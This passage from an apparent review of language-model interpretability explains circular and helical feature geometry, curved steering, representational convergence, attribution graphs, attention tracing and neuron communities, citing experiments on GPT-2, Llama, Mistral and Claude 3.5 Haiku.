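| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday or Wednesday from Saturday. With both coordinates, "two days after" becomes a rotation by θ = 102.9 degrees:

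x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

This takes Monday, (1, 0), to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. It also takes Saturday to (1, 0), so the calculation needs no special rule for the end of the week.

### Circles of weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. As with the French questions in an earlier example, the sparsity penalty favours using a single entry that points straight at an activation over combining two others. An SAE therefore tends to spread many entries around a circle, with neighbouring entries pointing in similar directions.

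The researchers grouped entries with high cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They then plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. The weekdays and the months each appeared in circular order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

Plotting any two unrelated features against each other also gives a two-dimensional picture, so Engels and colleagues needed to define when a feature is truly two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds of parts that are never active together. The weekday circle can't be split into independent parts because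 its coordinates depend on each other. If the first is −0.22, the second must be 0.97 or −0.97.

Real activations rarely meet such a definition exactly, so the researchers scored how close each group came to being irreducible. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the three circular ones ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers don't know why they found so few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret.

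To test whether models use the circles, they gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly do the task, so a model can form a shape without using it. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle. They replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts, so that it held no other information about the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the one for the other day.

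They also moved the activation to positions the model would not normally produce, both inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answers indicated that the angle encodes the day. Times between days also had sensible positions. For example, "very late" on a Monday lay slightly towards Tuesday.

These experiments show that the models use the circle, but not that they answer by rotating it. A model could instead read the day from its angle and do the arithmetic another way.

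### The number helix

Numbers have both an order and repeating properties, such as their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They found one direction along which the activations rise roughly in proportion to the number, and repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100 and described the activations as

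h(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each period T. The matrix C turns these nine quantities into a vector in the residual stream. With a single period, the points would form a helix, like a spiral staircase, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

A model can add two numbers on such a structure by adding their angles on each circle. The table shows this for 27 + 15.

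| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 15 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | Last two digits are 42 |

The straight part of the helix separates 42 from 142. The circles with shorter periods separate neighboring numbers more widely. The circle with period 100 places 42 and 43 only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would give the wrong answer, while the circle with period 10 places them 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles because they reduce such errors, and preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J would make many more mistakes if it added along the straight direction alone.

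They tested the description by activation patching. They gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced the vector at that number with an approximation of the vector for the right number. This table shows how much this raised the logit of the correct answer at the best layer.

| Replacement | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| The complete actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
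| Circles without the straight part | 6.83 |
| Principal components, as many as the helix has dimensions | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with as many terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The correctly ordered helix did less well than the principal components on division, multiplication and a simple equation, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

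Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J copies the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt, where MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b and later blocks convert it into an answer. Such a helix approximates the activations at the end of the prompt well, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that produces it. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Nikankin and others argue instead that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb carried out by specific neurons.

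Models may use ordinary addition to answer calendar questions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Feucht and others. According to its title, Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. For "five months after November", this could mean adding 5 to 11 and converting 16 to April. The interventions by Engels and colleagues don't rule this out, because such a calculation could also start from the month's position on the circle.

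### Steering along a curve

A quantity without a natural cycle can also form a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so it had inferred the mean and the spread.

The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. The activations moved along a smooth curve. When they varied the standard deviation and kept the mean at 500, the activations moved along another curve, roughly at right angles to the first.

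Because of the curvature, steering in a straight line can miss the activations in between. Suppose the activations for means of 300, 500 and 700 are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The usual method takes the difference between the two ends and adds half of it to the first, which gives (0, 0). This point is one unit away from the activation for 500. Passing through (0, 1) requires changing direction along the way.

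In Llama, steering along the straight line moved the predicted mean to 500 but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along a curve fitted through the average activations for the intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. This explains how a steering vector can have both the intended effect and an unwanted one, even when the researcher has estimated both end points well.

Linear probes still worked on the curve, telling the means apart with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.99, depending on the layer. However, a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less useful further along the curve. Steering with a series of probes also kept the spread stable, but only between means of about 300 and 500.

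Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only numerical data. Curved steering requires examples with known intermediate values, which are easy to make for the mean of a list and much harder for a concept like honesty.

### How word statistics produce circles

Karkada and colleagues trace many of these shapes to how often words occur together. Word-vector programs such as word2vec approximately choose vectors so that the dot product of two words matches a score for how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

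score(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Suppose a season scores 2 with itself, 1 with each neighbouring season and 0 with the opposite one. Subtracting the average of 1 leaves 1, 0 and −1. The vectors (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn have exactly these dot products. The seasons form a circle because their scores depend only on how far apart they are in the year, so training doesn't have to specify a circle.

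The researchers proved that the same holds for any number of evenly spaced items on a cycle. Their principal components are sine and cosine waves, and the slowest waves usually have the largest amplitude. Plotting the first two components therefore gives a circle, while later components add smaller ripples. Historical years, which don't repeat, form an open curve instead. These predictions matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only the word vectors.

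The theory also explains how a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from a curved representation. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave makes the estimate more precise. A successful probe is therefore no evidence that the model stores years along a single direction.

In one experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed all information about how often months occur together. The months still formed a circle, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". The order of the months can therefore come from the other words they occur with, even if no sentence mentions two months.

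### Correlated features and weight decay

The toy models in the section on superposition mostly used features that occurred independently, so any overlap between directions only caused errors. Overlap can be useful when features tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to compress lists of which words appear in Wikipedia passages.

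Suppose the vector for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.6 and a dot product of 0.2 with each of the vectors for "December" and "tree". If all three words are present, the reading for "Christmas" is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1, so the related words make up for the vector's shorter length. If only "December" and "tree" are present, the reading is 0.4. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can reduce or remove this false signal.

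This allows the weights to be smaller, which matters if training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. If a model keeps 10,000 words separate by filtering out interference, each word's vector needs a length of about 1, so the squares of all the weights add up to about 10,000. Using the correlations to compress the words into 1,000 dimensions can reduce that total to about 1,000. Weight decay therefore favours giving related words similar directions.

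Prieto and colleagues first tried this with 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, as in the original toy model. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

In the network trained on Wikipedia, words formed clear clusters by topic when it had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but became clear again when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. Context helped the network to recover rare words. For 81 per cent of the passages containing "Beatles", it reconstructed that word better from the whole passage than from the word alone.

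Correlations can't explain every circle. Small networks trained on modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, also form circles, even though no pair of numbers appears together more often than any other in their training data. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that record a value, such as an angle. With features that record a value, the circle appears because the calculation requires the sine and cosine of the angle.

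They built a similar example with a network that learned which of two American cities lies further north or west. Two probes could read the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when they kept only the directions for these coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only those directions.

GPT-2's unused weekday circle fits the explanation from correlations, since the model could have acquired it without learning to calculate with days. The number helix could also come from correlations, since numbers that are close together or share a last digit may occur in similar texts, but it could also have developed because it helps the model add.

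### Hierarchies

Other concepts are nested, as Osaka is in Japan and Japan is in Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied such hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

For each subject and level, the researchers fitted a linear formula that converts an item's vector into the vector for the category above it. Running the formula backwards gave a direction for each category, such as "part of Japan". For places, they fitted the formulas on examples from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested them on examples from Asia and Africa. The correct category's direction had the highest dot product with the item's vector in 53 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and subject.

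They also tried to change the models' answers by subtracting one category's direction and adding another's. This worked in 12 to 75 per cent of cases, with the lowest rates for research topics and for the largest model, Qwen3 14B. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's answer for Hank Aaron changed from baseball player to soccer player, but its answer for LeBron James remained basketball player.

The formulas worked best when the researchers limited them to about 150 to 250 of the models' 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. These dimensions differed between subjects. A formula fitted to one subject could often identify categories in another, but its directions were much worse at changing the model's answers there.

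The subjects occupy separate subspaces, but their vectors are arranged similarly within them. For instance, African places cluster together, and the vectors within the cluster vary with their level in the hierarchy. On a measure of overall shape, most pairs of hierarchies were about 0.3 to 2.5 apart, while a hierarchy and ordinary nouns from texts such as film reviews were around 4.3 apart. Some of this difference may be due to processing, because the vectors for the hierarchies came from the fitted formulas, while those for the nouns came directly from the model.

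### Do these shapes refute linear representation?

Circles refute the strong claim only if that claim requires one direction per concept. Engels and colleagues propose a version in which activations are sums of many sparse features, each with one or a few dimensions, whose subspaces are nearly at right angles to one another.

This version is still useful in most of the ways the original hypothesis was, since a probe can read a point on a circle with two dot products and ablation can remove the whole plane. But it makes single SAE entries less convincing as units of analysis, because one entry may cover only a short arc of a circle.

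Sarfati and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They tried to predict the activations for every combination of mean and spread by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread, and this failed. Mean and spread could be treated together as one larger feature, but if a feature may have any number of dimensions, that explanation is always available and the hypothesis no longer rules anything out.

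The number of dimensions needed can also depend on the required precision. In Karkada and colleagues' account, a few waves place a year roughly, and placing it more exactly takes more waves. A claim that a concept is linear should therefore specify the number of dimensions and the acceptable error.

### Do different models converge?

Many of these shapes occur in more than one model. Engels and colleagues found weekday circles in three models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in three. In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim. They proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if the models differ in design or one learns from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

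To test whether two models form the same shapes, researchers give both models the same inputs and compare how the resulting vectors relate to one another within each model. They don't compare coordinates directly because two models may hold the same arrangement in different rotations. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the overall arrangement of the inputs. Others count how often an input has the same nearest neighbours in both models.

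The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. Suppose "cat" is at a distance of 1 from "dog", 2 from "horse" and 9 from "car" in one model, and at distances of 1, 5 and 6 in another. "Cat" has the same two nearest neighbours in both models, but the distances differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues themselves reported only a very weak trend when they used CKA.

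Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that these scores also tend to rise when models simply become wider or deeper. More layers, for example, give researchers more pairs of layers to choose from when reporting the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that the vector for "cat" in one model might be paired with the vector for "bridge" in the other, and measured the similarity again. If two models score 0.40 with the correct pairs and 0.35 with shuffled ones, the 0.40 is weak evidence of a shared arrangement.

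After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Nearest neighbours still matched, even between text models and image models, but the distances to them no longer did. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which things are close to each other.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the contrast between local and overall similarity is still hard to interpret, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Those that keep their trend compare the identities of neighbours, while many of the others compare distances or coordinates.

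Models may also converge because most of them learn from similar collections of text, rather than because each has independently discovered the structure of the world. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that similar word statistics will produce similar circles and curves. This explanation applies less directly to the agreement between text and images, though things that appear together in photographs often appear together in sentences too.

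vec2vec, a method from 2025, translates text embeddings from one model to another without paired examples. It is never given both models' vectors for the same sentence, so it has to rely on similarities between the two collections as a whole. A perfectly regular circle of weekdays would not help by itself, because it could be rotated into seven positions that look the same. To match the weekdays, the method needs irregularities in the circle, or links between weekdays and other concepts, that are similar in both models. Successful translation is therefore evidence that text models share structure, but it doesn't show whether models trained on images share it too.

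## How does a model combine its representations to answer a prompt?

When a model answers a prompt, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP blocks do much of the computation that produces new information from it. To explain a particular answer, researchers have to follow this process through dozens of layers.

### How context changes a word's vector

Suppose the token embedding for "bank" is (1, 1), where the first number stands for finance and the second for rivers. In "river bank", an attention head at "bank" gives 90 per cent of its weight to "river" and converts the vector for "river" into (−1, 1). If the other 10 per cent contributes nothing, the head adds (−0.9, 0.9) to the vector for "bank", which becomes (0.1, 1.9). In "savings bank", the same head might add (0.9, −0.9), giving (1.9, 0.1). The two vectors for "bank" were identical before the head changed them, and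 their cosine similarity is now 0.10.

A clue can settle a word's meaning in that word's own vector only if the clue comes first, because attention can't use later tokens. In "The bank was covered in reeds", the vector for "bank" stays ambiguous, and the model can combine "bank" with "reeds" only in the vectors for "reeds" and the tokens after it.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured such changes in 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five prompts about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, emotional associations or general knowledge. They then subtracted the word's vector in the neutral prompt from its vector in each of the other five and called the difference the word's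 displacement.

Hu and colleagues found that a prompt moves different words by different vectors, and that no single direction accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in these displacements. But the spread they report corresponds to a typical angle of only 38 to 50 degrees between a word's displacement and the average one, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions in such large spaces. One vector therefore captures a good part of what a prompt does to a word. Hu and colleagues likewise consider steering with a single vector a useful approximation that leaves out meaningful differences between words.

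Some of these differences are predictable. Concrete words moved in more similar directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

The pattern also carries over between models. To predict how "violin" moves in Llama, for example, the researchers measured which other words move like "violin" in Qwen, then averaged those words' displacements in Llama with the same weights. This predicted the direction and relative size of the displacement better than shuffled weights did.

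A context can also convey a concept that no single word in it names. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) studied lists of words that share a concept. Two lists for the same concept produced more similar displacements than lists for different concepts, even when the lists shared no tokens.

### MLP blocks as key-value memories

After attention brings information together at a token, the MLP block can respond to the combination. Geva and colleagues (2021) describe the block as a key-value memory, in which a neuron's input weights are its key and the vector it adds to the residual stream is its value.

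Suppose the three numbers in h represent whether the current token is "Jordan", whether the previous token was "Michael", and how strongly the vector encodes basketball. For "Michael Jordan", h is (1, 1, 0) once an attention head has copied over the previous token. A ReLU neuron with the key (1, 1, 0) and a bias of −1 has an activation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If its value is (0, 0, 2), adding it to h gives (1, 1, 2), which encodes basketball as well as the name. The neuron stays inactive for "river Jordan" and "Michael Jackson" because each contains only one of the two tokens.

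An MLP block adds up the values of all the neurons whose keys match the input to some degree, whereas an ordinary lookup table returns only the entry that matches exactly. A fact therefore needn't have its own neuron, which fits Shone and Dunlap's results.

### How attribution graphs work

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features that are active on one prompt influence each other and the model's next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to build such graphs at Anthropic. They start by replacing the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one block, whereas each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

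ŷ_l = Σ W_(k→l) a_k, added up over all layers k ≤ l

Here a_k is the list of active features at layer k. One feature can replace a series of nearly identical features in successive layers, which shortens the chains in the graph. In one example, the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders to 2.3.

The replacement isn't exact, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference from the real MLP outputs. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at the values from the original run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

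effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a feature for Dallas has an activation of 4 and connects to a feature for Texas with a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. If a feature for "state" contributes 0.6 and an error term contributes −0.2, the total input is 2.4.

A complete graph can have millions of such connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs and convert each contribution to a share of the total. In the example, Dallas provides 2/2.8 = 71 per cent of the input to Texas. If Texas provides half of the input to a feature that makes the model write "Austin", the path from Dallas through Texas has a strength of 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.36. A feature's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output, and the researchers remove the least influential features. The default settings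 typically remove about 90 per cent of the nodes while losing 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

Finally, the researchers group features with similar roles by hand and test the resulting graph on the original model. They suppress a group, usually by multiplying its activations by a negative number, and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts. This test is needed because the graph describes the replacement model, and the original might reach the same answer in another way.

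### How a model recalls Michael Jordan's sport

Ameisen and colleagues traced how a small 18-layer model completed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gave "basketball" a probability of 65 per cent.

The model first has to combine the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan". The graph contained a first-layer feature that responded to the pair, but also features for "Michael", for other celebrities, and for Michael Jordan together with unrelated things. One of these features was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The researchers grouped all these features together without working out how each contributes, so this first step of the recall remains the least clear.

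One path leads from the name to features for basketball, which make "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. A separate path starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the probability of sports in general. The name also connects directly to the answer through attention heads alone. Suppressing either the name or the word "sport" made "basketball" much less likely but had less effect on the features on the other path, which confirms that the two paths are largely separate.

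The model therefore produces its answer by adding up several partial contributions, none of which has to contain the whole fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the same two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They report that nearly every prompt they studied involved several parallel paths. When the model adds two numbers, for example, one path estimates the approximate sum and another works out the last digit.

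In Haiku, recall also depends on features that represent being unable to answer. Features for well-known people such as Michael Jordan suppress them, but the invented name Michael Batkin does not. This suppression can lead to a wrong answer when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When Haiku made up a paper title and attributed it to a real researcher, familiarity with the name appeared, in the graph, to have suppressed the features that would normally lead it to decline.

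### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but the model might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, one path leads from Dallas to Texas, and another leads from "capital" to features that favour naming a capital city. The two paths meet at features that favour "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas.

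The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened those for Texas and "Austin" but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features had little effect on those for Texas but weakened the features for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed those features directly, the model's answer was no longer a capital.

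In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This result is hard to explain with a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Later layers must have used the intermediate representation of the state to find its capital. The result doesn't show how much of the original answer came from this path and how much from the memorised link. Replacing the representation of Texas with that of a place outside the United States sometimes took a stronger intervention, which suggests that the mechanism is better suited to American states.

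Models can also combine more than two separate representations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The task has three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. The researchers could change each part without changing the other two. For example, they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used, although the synonym features had to be set to six times their normal activation.

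### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model produces one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming line by improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that it had improvised in this way.

The graph led back to the newline token between the two lines. At that token, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word. They also contributed to the word "like", through features that are active before comparisons, so the planned ending influenced the words before it.

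When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both rhymes and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline, which is good evidence that the model stores the plan there and retrieves it later.

Researchers repeated the test on 25 other poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. For a poem about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a poem about rain, adding the "rabbit" features led to a line ending in "hare", so these features may encode the animal as well as the word.

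Planning of this kind is compatible with training on next-token prediction because later tokens can attend to the newline, so information computed there can improve later predictions. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not have planned ahead in the other poems, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

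### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the cases they present as successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. The Dallas and rabbit cases show that a model can use intermediate steps and plans, but not how often it does so.

One reason is that the transcoder misses part of what the MLP blocks compute. In Haiku, its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of the smaller 18-layer model with the transcoder, without error terms, and tested it on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. It predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the cases. In a graph, the error terms feed into other features, but nothing explains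 where they come from. For a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, error terms made up nearly everything on the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

Features can also be too narrow. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features favoured "during" in some of the prompts. Grouping features by hand solves this for a single prompt, but makes it harder to tell whether two prompts rely on the same mechanism.

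Even an accurate transcoder might compute its outputs differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for choosing experiments. In another test, they made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over subsequent layers, so long chains in a graph need more testing than single steps.

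Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find anything dangerous with this method would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

The original graphs also don't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows a connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

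### How a head selects a token

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months later. Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, so if each residual vector is a sum of features, a head's score for two tokens is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ f_i g_j (u_iᵀ W v_j)

Here f_i and u_i are the strength and direction of feature i at the current token, and g_j and v_j are the same for feature j at the earlier token. The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. The largest terms in the sum show which pairs of features account for the attention. The full formula also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

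In the Aunt Sally example, one set of heads first records at the token "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads give high scores to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

A model can check a statement without first working out the right answer. When researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow, they found that one set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and another set does so if they don't. Each set adds different information, which leads to "Yes" or "No". The researchers found no clear evidence of the process they had expected, in which the model recalls the colour of a banana and then compares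 it with "yellow". Strengthening a feature for red and weakening one for yellow in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23.

Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The scores also don't fully explain attention. Softmax makes the tokens compete, so a head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored low.

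Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a system from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that replaces both the attention and the MLP blocks of the small open model Qwen3-1.7B with interpretable components.

### The binding problem

A model reading "Ann has a red car and Ben has a blue car" has to represent which colour belongs to whom, which is known as the binding problem. If it only added the directions for Ann, Ben, red and blue into one vector, the result would be the same with the colours swapped.

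Attention can solve this because each token has its own vector. Suppose earlier heads have tagged each colour with its owner, adding (1, 0) for Ann at "red" and (0, 1) for Ben at "blue". If the question is about Ben's car, a later head could use the query (0, 3). The scores are 0 for "red" and 3 for "blue", which softmax turns into 5 and 95 per cent, so the head mostly copies "blue". The tag could encode the owner's name or be an arbitrary marker shared by tokens that belong together. Ameisen and colleagues mention the second possibility, a "binding ID vector", citing Feng and Steinhardt.

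Multiple-choice questions require binding too, since the model has to connect each letter with its answer. Kamath and colleagues studied a question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. They hypothesized that the model copies the letter B to the tokens for 1945, where a "correct answer" feature is also active. A later head could then find the correct answer and retrieve its letter.

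The scores supported this account. The relevant heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the prompt required a choice between options. The researchers also suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to another option, which changed the model's choice. But error terms obscured how the model identified 1945 as correct. This is also a fairly easy case of binding, because the head only has to find the correct option, not the one that belongs to a particular person.

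*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes a more general approach, splitting the space in which queries and keys interact into small subspaces and looking for those where a match produces high attention. In language models, some of these subspaces encode categories of meaning and others binding. Kamath and colleagues list binding between entities among the problems they have yet to study.

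### Circuits made of neurons

Building a graph from the model's own neurons avoids the large amount of compute needed to train transcoders, as well as their approximation errors. Ameisen and colleagues tried this by ignoring all activations below a threshold, but the graphs were worse than those made of transcoder features on every measure they used.

Arora and colleagues got better results by changing how they select neurons. For a pair of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, they multiply the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference for one verb form changes with that activation. They calculate the gradient with the model's attention weights and other nonlinear steps frozen, much as in an attribution graph, but test the selected neurons in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the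 choice between verb forms almost perfectly.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B. Small groups of neurons connected a city to its state, and altering them changed the answer. Because this experiment used a different model and no transcoder, the intermediate step is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's method.

These studies start from a task the researchers chose. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, published by Goodfire in November 2026, instead searched 10 million prompts for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly work together. The researchers scored each neuron at the last token of a prompt by its activation times the gradient of the predicted token's log probability, ignoring the sign. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and connected neurons that appeared together more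 often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used a standard algorithm to divide this network into communities of up to 128 neurons.

To test a community on new prompts, the researchers removed its neurons and checked whether the prediction changed. They also kept those neurons and removed nearly all the others in the same layers, to see whether the prediction stayed the same. They left in place a few neurons that matter for a large share of prompts. A third test confirmed that the layers affected the prediction, since otherwise any group of neurons would seem to be enough to preserve it.

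In the clearest example, six neurons in six layers make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. The researchers measured the effect by KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

| Neurons in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All except the six | 4.99 |
| Only the six and four that are almost always important | 0.053 |
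| Only the four that are almost always important | 3.15 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and removing six at random usually had almost no effect. In a closer study of 100 prompts, the researchers kept only the community and the four general neurons, then removed members of the community one at a time. Removing any single member had hardly any effect, even though one of them could produce most of the community's effect alone. Someone who removed only that neuron would wrongly conclude that it wasn't involved. Other communities lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

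The method found thousands of communities, including ones that close brackets, complete phrases such as "each other" and help with multiplication. Removing the 42 neurons for multiplication changed the model's completion of "799 = 17 x" from 47 to 43.

Together, the communities explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction for 10.3 per cent of new prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. When the researchers required a single community to explain at least 12 layers, the figure fell to 3.3 per cent. Most of the behaviours are also quite simple. A language model labelled 42.3 per cent of the classified communities as common phrases and only 3.7 per cent as retrieval and computation.

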